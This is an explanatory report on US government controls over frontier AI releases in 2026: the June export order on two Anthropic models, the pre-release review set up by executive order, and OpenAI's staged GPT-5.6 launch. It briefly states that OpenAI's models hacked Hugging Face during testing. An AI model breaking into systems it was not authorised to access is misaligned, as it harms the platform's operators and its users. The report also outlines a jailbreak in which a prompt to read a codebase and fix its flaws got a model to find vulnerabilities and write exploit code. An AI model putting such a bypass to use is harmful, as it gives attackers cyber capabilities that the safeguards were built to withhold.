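# Government-ordered changes to AI models before release, and who decides what a developer may sell abroad

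## What governments can require of an AI developer, and when

A frontier model is one of the most generally capable AI models of its time. American developers long decided for themselves when to release these models and to whom, though some let government testers examine them first. In 2026 the federal government began to intervene. It asked OpenAI to hold back a new model from the public, and for 18 days in June it required a licence before any foreigner could use two Anthropic models. Officials said they were worried about computer security. The newest models can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them, which helps both those who defend networks and those who attack them.

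The disputes that followed were about who may require a developer to change a model before releasing it, and who decides whether the developer may sell the use of that model abroad. The decision about foreign sales could belong to the company, its own government, or the government of the buyer's country. The two issues are separate more often than one might expect. A government can be satisfied with a model's protections at home and still not want a rival state to have it. It can also restrict foreign customers without having any particular objection to them, because export law is the quickest tool available.

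### What the developer sells

An AI model consists of learned numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model without its developer. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers or those of cloud companies, and sell hosted access. Customers type into an app or have their software send requests through a programming interface (API). The server runs the model and returns only the answer.

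Safeguards are any measures a developer uses to stop a hosted model from giving harmful help. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes several layers. The company trains the model to decline dangerous requests, runs safety classifiers while the model is in use, and analyses patterns of use afterwards for signs of abuse. The classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers as they pass and block the ones they flag as dangerous. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, which means users have some reasonable requests refused.

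A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a single behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If that is right, a government that demands better safeguards can get a model that is harder and more expensive to misuse, but it can't get a guarantee that the safeguards will always hold.

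These outer layers make up much of the product. The two models that the Commerce Department restricted in June, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a few organisations for defensive security work.

### Why a hosted model can be recalled and published weights cannot

A developer that hosts its model can quickly cut off access or deploy changes for all users. The June order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and the company announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it was removing both models for all users. The order concerned only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A new classifier may take weeks to build and test, but once it runs on the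 server, it applies to every customer's next request.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot change or shut off the copies that others have downloaded. People who hold those copies can run the model without any classifier, and can train it further until it stops refusing. A government can make the developer take down the download page, but the existing copies will still work. An order covering this kind of model can therefore do much only before release. With a hosted model, a government can, at least in principle, wait until a problem appears and act then.

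Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities, complicates that. A rival with hosted access can send a great many questions and train on the answers without ever seeing the weights. The copy may be poor, but cutting off the rival's account doesn't remove what its model has already learned. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warns more generally that a government cannot un-export a capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof of danger may mean acting too late.

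### The forms of intervention

Governments have a fairly short menu, and the United States tried nearly all of it within two months of 2026.

- Early access for government testers: in May the Commerce Department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.
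- A delay: in June two White House offices asked OpenAI to put off the general release of its GPT-5.6 model, as Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).
- A required change to safeguards: Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 before the Commerce Department lifted its June order.
- An approved customer list: GPT-5.6 went first to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, by the count in Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).
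- A licence for foreign users: the June order obliged Anthropic to get one before giving any foreign person access, its own foreign employees included, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).
- A ban: the same order worked as one in practice, since Anthropic could comply at short notice only by switching both models off for everybody.

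These measures overlap. OpenAI's delay and its customer list were a single measure, since the companies on the list could use the model in a limited preview from June 26 while the public waited 13 days for the launch on July 9. A licence requirement can be a minor burden or almost a ban, depending on how readily the government grants licences. The requirement for Mythos 5 began as a rule about foreigners, but in effect it became a list of approved customers on June 26, when a Commerce Department letter exempted certain trusted partners (organisations allowed to use a model before the general public or instead of it).

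Early access gives officials knowledge on which they might base any of the other requirements, even though it looks like the mildest and burdens the developer least. NIST notes that developers frequently give government testers a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that the testers can see what the underlying model can do.

### Orders, conditions and requests

When a developer holds back a model, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is obeying a legal order, negotiating to have one lifted, or voluntarily doing what a government asked because it thinks refusing would be unwise.

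The letter of June 12 was a legal order. If a transaction is covered by such a letter, a company that goes ahead without authorisation violates the export regulations. *BIS Issues New Guidance Targeting Diversion Risks*, a note from the law firm Steptoe, adds that the government treats this the same as breaching any other licence requirement.

The new classifier's status was less clear. Mayer Brown describes the letter as imposing a licence requirement, which governs who may receive an item but does not by itself oblige the maker to redesign anything. Anthropic changed the safeguards while the order was in force, and presents the change as a fix it worked out closely with the government. The Washington Examiner, in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*, reported that the controls were lifted after the company added safeguards. Safeguards can become a condition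 for lifting an order in this way even if the government has no legal power over product design, because the company badly wants the restriction gone and offers what it thinks will end it.

OpenAI said that it began with a limited preview at the government's request and that it had shared the participants' names with the government. When the wider launch came, a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official rejected that phrase, saying that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies" and that no permission was required or granted. This may well be legally correct, but OpenAI still waited, and said the arrangement was not its preferred way to release a model.

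The official pointed to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2. It sets up a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance. That is narrower than a bar on mandatory licensing, which is how the official read the order, according to Axios. A later section preserves any authority the law already gives each department, including the Commerce Department's power over exports, which the department used against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

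So the government can back a request made under the voluntary framework with an order under a different law. Officials approached OpenAI while the order to Anthropic was still in force. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more accepting of the description "voluntary", and warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. The size of those gaps depends on what developers believe would happen to one that declined.

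### The vocabulary of export control

Under the letter that ended the June order, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export the two models, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country. It also no longer needed one for deemed exports or deemed re-exports.

An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* adds "in any manner", so sending a file counts as much as shipping physical goods. A re-export moves the item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes the item's user or use within one foreign country.

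A deemed export occurs when someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats the release as an export to that person's own country, so if an Indian engineer on a work visa reads controlled source code in a California office, that counts as an export to India. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* defines "release" broadly, to include conversation and letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology. A deemed re-export is the same event in a third country. Lawyers dispute whether someone who only sends questions to a hosted model receives controlled technology or source code, and Mayer Brown describes the government's claim that they do as novel.

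An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item to a foreign country or person. A company ordinarily checks published regulations to find out whether it needs one. The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, telling it that certain transactions now need a licence, how officials will judge applications, and how to apply. The letters can cover items that were not previously controlled. Chip companies received them in 2022, before the public rule that October on sales to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). The government does not publish the letters, and those to chip firms typically concerned particular counterparties, as Just Security notes in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic, by contrast, covered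 every foreign national anywhere.

A published rule is slower and more open. In November 2026 the bureau issued one, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires licences when foreign data centres supply large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips to companies based in China and certain other countries. It took effect at once, but anyone can read it, it applies to all companies equally, and the public had 60 days to comment. It also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which had extended export controls to model weights but which the government never enforced.

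### Which agency does what

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs export controls on civilian goods that also have military uses. It acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which implement the act. Of the agencies described here, only BIS can issue decisions on foreign access that directly bind a developer, but it does not always make those decisions itself. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the June letter, and the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the November rule.

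The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is also part of Commerce, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It tests models under agreements with developers, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It tested the old and new safeguards on Fable 5 and ran the additional tests on GPT-5.6 before the public launch. Hoefer points out that there is no published standard for which CAISI test results lead to which BIS restrictions.

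The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, coordinates cybersecurity policy across the government. It made the request to OpenAI together with the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of War's electronic intelligence service, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" and so fall under the voluntary review. The director uses a classified test of the models' ability in cyber operations. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, notes that the order could have given this decision to a civilian body such as Commerce but did not. A developer may ask the government whether its own model qualifies, but outsiders cannot check which models do. In August, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry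 did not know the thresholds, the models covered or the list of trusted partners. The framework was still unpublished in October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

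## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market lasted less than three weeks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed it in one letter, relaxed it in a second and withdrew it in a third. The public knows what the letters said mainly from journalists who obtained copies. Much of the other information about the order comes from unnamed officials and unnamed people close to Anthropic, who contradict each other.

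### From the release to the letter

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. Mythos 5 went only to partners in Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use Anthropic's strongest models to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own software.

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and also sells access to its models through its cloud business. Its researchers tested Fable 5 that week and found a way of prompting it that got past its safeguards. The model identified a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. (Anthropic later reported that weaker models could do the same.)

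According to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. They report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday, June 11, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. But Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, cite a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the administration had asked the company for feedback. Amazon has declined to give details. Herrera and Nolan add that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, including those of other labs, though the order that followed covered only Anthropic's.

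White House officials asked the NSA to help review the finding. The agency said it believed users could indeed remove Fable 5's safeguards, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). On the morning of Friday, June 12, Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross and others met to discuss what to do. Senior officials then held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline.

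### What the letter of June 12 required

Lutnick's letter to Amodei required Anthropic to obtain an individually validated licence, which the government grants for a particular transaction, before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the requirement as applying "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". It also covered deemed exports, so it applied to foreigners inside the United States. The export regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States.

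The order took effect immediately. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it would remain in force until the Bureau of Industry and Security revised or rescinded it in a later letter, and Anthropic had to apply for licences through the bureau's ordinary online portal. Lutnick warned that failure to comply would bring "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to a copy of the letter quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

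Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets the bureau require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

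In the letter, Lutnick named a category of risk, use by foreign military intelligence, because the regulation he relied on requires one, but he gave no facts to show that the risk existed. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would make possible. The letter is therefore consistent with both Reuters, which reported that officials feared use by foreign military intelligence, and Bloomberg, which reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions.

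### How a ban on foreigners became a worldwide shutdown

Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. This would have mattered far less under an ordinary ban on foreign sales, because a company can block most foreign customers by checking where their internet connections come from. But the deemed-export clause also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Under the letter, any use of Fable 5 by a French student in Boston needed a licence, and a location check would not have blocked it. Anthropic said the model was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and it faced criminal penalties if it misclassified their nationality.

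The government may also have wanted the shutdown, which would mean it used a rule about foreigners to remove a product from Americans too. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official says that Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising that the letter in effect meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. The account rests on that one official, but it fits what both sides report about the calls earlier that day, when officials asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down altogether.

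### Two accounts of the day

The fullest public statement of the government's case came from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (mjtsai, 2026) reproduces the central part of his June 13 post. Sacks wrote that Fable is Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails fail, people who should not have Mythos's cyber abilities get them. He pointed out that Anthropic had itself promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon in need of regulation. On this argument, Anthropic was responsible for patching any vulnerability, "big or small".

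Anthropic responded on the evening of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that the government had given it "only verbal evidence" of one potential jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic said the flaws found this way were minor and already known. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process grounded in technical facts. It argued that if recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak became the general standard, no developer could release anything new.

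They also disagree about what happened on the calls. The table sets the versions beside each other.

| Disputed point | Officials and Sacks | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| What officials asked for | Fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | Withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes |
| What they told the company | They had "proof", after the NSA looked at Amazon's findings | No details of the threat |
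| How long they tried persuasion | Hours of "begging" | One deadline, and no request to work together |
| How Amodei answered | He refused, and treated the fault as isolated | He never refused to fix anything |
| Whether the government had accepted the release | Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway | The government tested the model and approved it |

The June 12 letter contained no technical account of the fault, according to a public statement Anthropic made that evening, and Bloomberg's reading of the letter supports this. Officials were at least partly right about Anthropic's attitude, since the same statement said the company thought the fault too small to justify withdrawing the model.

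The same statement weakens the complaint about verbal evidence. Anthropic wrote that it had already reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed was the basis for the order. So even if the government offered nothing in writing, the company knew roughly what the fault was by that evening, though it may not have known at noon.

The two sides give conflicting accounts of the calls, and neither has published notes or a recording. Cai and Haslett do not name Sacks among the participants, so his claim that "Dario refused" may well be second-hand. The officials who spoke to them were less categorical. According to the fuller text of their story, *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls* (2026), Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to pulling the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". A person close to Anthropic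 disputed that account after publication, saying that there had been no begging, "just a declared 90 minute deadline".

Both versions fit the timing. By the company side's account, officials first asked for Amodei around noon and had him on the phone within 75 minutes. The letter came about four hours later, which left time for both a long argument and a 90-minute ultimatum. Most likely, Amodei declined to take Fable 5 down that afternoon but did not refuse to repair it. Officials who wanted the model offline first would have seen this as a refusal.

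The evidence that the government approved the launch is weaker than Anthropic's side suggests. The company says it received explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), and a person close to it told Reuters the same. Another person close to the company told Cai and Haslett only that the government had not objected in several conversations. In its written statement, Anthropic claimed weeks of joint testing but did not mention approval. The June 2 executive order had set up no approval procedure, so it is unclear what form an approval would have taken. Officials say they had made clear to Anthropic that this launch would be the first test of that order, according to several sources in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

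### Other reasons that officials gave

On the night of the order, an official gave Axios an explanation other than the jailbreak. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), the official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Sacks gave a different condition the next day, writing that the administration hoped to lift the order as soon as Anthropic fixed the fault.

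*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that the order also stemmed from suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Some weeks earlier, the administration had approved a list of 111 trusted organisations for Mythos, many of them overseas, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The White House says it threatened export controls at that point. A source close to Anthropic says the company cut off a global telecommunications firm when asked, and that no threat was needed. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

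If that is right, the Amazon report gave officials an opportunity to do something part of the government already wanted. According to Fortune (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations with the company, presumably meaning the calls on June 12. Lutnick's letter doesn't resolve the matter, because the risk it cites, diversion to foreign military intelligence, could refer equally well to a weak safeguard or a suspect customer.

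Relations between the government and Anthropic were already bad because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk in March, after Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that earlier disputes had anything to do with the order, and no published document shows that they did.

### Two weeks of talks and the letter of June 26

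Over the weekend, Lutnick and Cairncross spoke with Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer, and Sarah Heck, its head of policy. On Monday, June 15, the company's security researchers met government staff, including CAISI's model testers, at the Commerce Department. The order was still in force when the meeting ended. A person briefed on the meeting told WIRED that the return of Fable 5 would probably depend on Anthropic fully resolving the jailbreak concerns. This demand was awkward because Anthropic had just written that no one could currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks.

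Meanwhile, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. On June 18, a bipartisan group of House members asked why the administration had imposed them and whether other companies should expect the same. Duncan (2026) reported that the administration had still given no official explanation. On June 23, a customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

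Most of what is known about the technical talks comes from the government's side. The US official who spoke to Axios said that Anthropic came to Washington wanting to show it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA judged its changes not good enough, which led to further changes. The heads of various agencies then gradually approved the changes, the official said. Anthropic's published timeline mentions no rejected version and describes only the new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report. The order had not gone through interagency review. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

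Lutnick first eased the order in a letter on Friday, June 26, addressed to Brown instead of Amodei. He wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that suitable safeguards were now in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Under the terms quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the entities listed in an annex, to those entities' foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. The annex covered more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

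The rule about foreigners had shut out American institutions only because Anthropic could not tell which of their staff were foreign. Lutnick exempted whole organisations, including their foreign employees, so Anthropic no longer had to check and could switch the model back on for them.

The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For a few days, Anthropic could supply Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to approved organisations, while Fable 5 stayed unavailable to everyone. This had some logic, because officials could control the risk from Mythos 5 by choosing its users, but Fable 5 was for the general public, so they had to rely on its safeguards. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of entities "at any time". He also wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, but gave no details.

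### The withdrawal and the return of access

Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls in a letter to Brown dated June 30. He also announced the withdrawal on X, where he said he based the decision on the bureau's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, as quoted in FOX Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

Fable 5 returned on Wednesday, July 1, for users worldwide on Anthropic's apps and developer platform. Access through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds was to follow as quickly as the company could arrange it. Mythos 5 returned more slowly. Anthropic had restored it for the US organisations approved on June 26, and wrote on June 30 that it was still coordinating with the government on extending access to other Glasswing partners at home and abroad. The legal requirement had ended by then, so the coordination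 was at least formally voluntary.

### What Anthropic promised in return

In its announcement of June 30 Anthropic listed four commitments to the government.

- Early access: designated government partners will get expanded access, before broad release, to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security. They can test its safeguards as well as its abilities, with Anthropic's technical staff working alongside them.
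- Information sharing: Anthropic will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, hand over the new safeguards it builds in response for independent testing, and provide its threat reports before it publishes them.
- Joint research: the company will set up dedicated teams for shared government priorities and allot a significant amount of computing power to government testing and research.
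- A common standard: it will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary bar for security and evaluation, and contribute tests and tools of its own.

Anthropic described the list as a mix of existing work and new proposals, and it had already been cooperating with government testers for nearly two years.

The June 30 letter does contain written commitments by Anthropic, but they are shorter and vaguer. Frenkel and Swanson, who saw the letter, list three: to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols and standards for these and future models, and to inform it of malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider and to reimpose a licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments" (quoted in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, 2026).

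That clause makes the three promises a written condition for keeping the controls lifted. Anthropic's own four promises only partly overlap with them. Information sharing matches the promise to report malicious activity. Early access and a common standard are plausible ways of working on "protocols and standards", though accounts of the letter mention neither by name. The research teams and the computing power appear only in Anthropic's announcement. Accounts of the letter also don't list the new classifier among the promises. Lutnick treated the safeguards as steps Anthropic had already taken, writing that it had "taken steps" to address the risks.

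The precise terms of the commitments remain undisclosed, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. The letter does not define a breach, and it gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal before the controls return. Keeping every commitment would not fully protect the company, because Lutnick also reserved the right to act if circumstances changed.

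## The US review of models before release

The June order targeted only Anthropic, but over the same months the government was building a nominally voluntary review for all the leading American developers. The review grew out of testing agreements signed in May. President Trump outlined it in Executive Order 14409 on June 2, and officials finished the detailed terms in August but did not publish them.

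### The testing agreements of May 2026

CAISI already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024 when it announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5. The earlier agreements continued in an updated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST said CAISI had renegotiated them to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the president's AI Action Plan.

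CAISI evaluates a model before its public release and can continue assessing it afterwards. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. The agreements are also meant to support "voluntary product improvements", so CAISI evidently hoped that developers would change their models in response to its findings. NIST did not announce any power to delay a release or attach conditions to it.

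The White House was considering an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting all new models before release, according to a New York Times report summarised in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to block them, while others wanted it to do more. Some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines before anyone may sell them. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that both the May draft and the final text ruled that approach out.

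Axios reported that political infighting over how strict and how mandatory to make the programme delayed the order for weeks. The original draft asked for access up to 90 days before release, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). The final order cut this to 30 days, which on paper was a win for the officials who wanted a light review.

The order departed less from earlier policy than the arguments over it suggest. Trump had revoked President Biden's AI order in January 2025 (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026), but the Biden White House had also relied on voluntary commitments from leading developers to test their systems before release. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a note from the law firm Skadden, treat the new framework as a continuation of that approach that shifts its focus to cybersecurity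 and national security.

### How the order works

Section 3 of the White House order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until August 1, to create a classified test and a voluntary framework around it.

The NSA's director classifies a model as a "covered frontier model" if it reaches a set threshold on the test. The director first consults the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others, none of whom has a veto. Because the test concerns only cyber ability, a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the order's definition. Officials share the results with developers "as appropriate", so the government decides how much of them a company sees.

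A developer can ask whether a model is covered while still building it. If the developer then gives the government its 30 days of access, agreed terms cover confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer can also work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners. Many accounts, including *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), instead place them before the public release. The order sets no limit on how long the trusted partners may have the model to themselves. A developer could therefore follow the order exactly, hand over its model for 30 days, and still face an open-ended wait before it could sell to everyone else.

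That middle stage has a defensive purpose. A model that finds software flaws is most useful to defenders if they get it before attackers do, because they can patch the flaws first. In the same order, Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such tools, including covered models where appropriate. He also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate how vulnerabilities are found and patches are distributed.

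Section 3 ends by stating that it does not authorise a mandatory licence, and the order sets no penalty for developers that decline to take part. The order also gives participating developers very little protection, because under a standard closing clause it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. If officials kept a model for 45 days, the company could not sue under the order to enforce the 30-day limit.

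The order gives officials no decision to make when the 30 days are up. The classified test determines whether a model is covered, but not whether it is safe enough to release. This fits the claim that the review is only a look at the model. It also means that officials who want to stop or change a release have to do so informally or under some other law.

### The framework of August 2026

On August 3, a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline. The official would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

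The next day officials went through it with companies at the White House. Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms as attending, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, adds Google. But a source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework itself. Companies that were not invited had to rely on press reports for information about it.

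Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on that meeting. They told Axios that the framework defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". If the account is right, the August definition is looser than the June order's, which depended on a measured level of cyber ability. The classified test may supply the missing precision, but a company that has not seen it cannot tell.

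During the 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees would have limited access. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If he is right, this would be a substantial demand, because developers use their unreleased models heavily in their own work. It would also address the harm a model can do before release, which release rules usually miss. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models, one of them not yet public, had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. Testers would then see roughly what customers will get, but a serious problem found at that stage would take a lot of work to fix.

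The framework exempts open-weight models and does not restrict them after release. The exemption has a practical case, since no one can recall published weights, but this also makes a check before publication more valuable. The exemption also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most, though a voluntary American review could hardly have reached them anyway. Nolan reports that some American companies that publish weights are unhappy about being left out because they fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told the industry they might extend the framework to open models later.

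Defenders of the secrecy cite national security and say that the document is still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the test but none "to hide how the program works". The order supports this distinction, because it classifies the test but leaves open whether the framework is classified. The White House official conceded the point to Axios, saying that the government does not have to broadcast something merely because it is unclassified. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework's text. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner listed several open questions, including whether the framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

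### The staged release of GPT-5.6

In late June, more than a month before the framework was due, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

OpenAI had shown the White House what the model could do, and had been discussing its release with officials since before Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On Wednesday, June 24, Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. In Techopedia's stronger account, Lutnick reportedly warned Altman not to release the model publicly without prior approval.

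Altman told his staff in a memo the same day that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), mentioned only sharing the partners' names, not submitting them for approval. The memo is probably more accurate, because Altman was explaining to employees how the next two weeks would work and had less need to be diplomatic.

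The source said that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own results partly support this. On ExploitBench, a test of the ability to exploit software flaws, the most powerful version of GPT-5.6 was competitive with Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that had alarmed officials in April, while producing about a third as much text. But OpenAI judged that the model did not reach "Critical", the top level of cyber risk on its own scale. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and the building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete working attack on its own. The preview also covered two cheaper and less capable versions.

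Altman announced the limited launch on X as "bad news", according to the Center for American Progress. OpenAI argued that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and others. It said it had agreed because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". OpenAI evidently expected that refusing would delay the broader release even longer.

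During the preview, CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions, Axios reported. Axios did not report any required change like Anthropic's new classifier. The restriction divided the president's allies. David Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic two weeks earlier, wrote that the country would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

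### The July report on who chooses the first users

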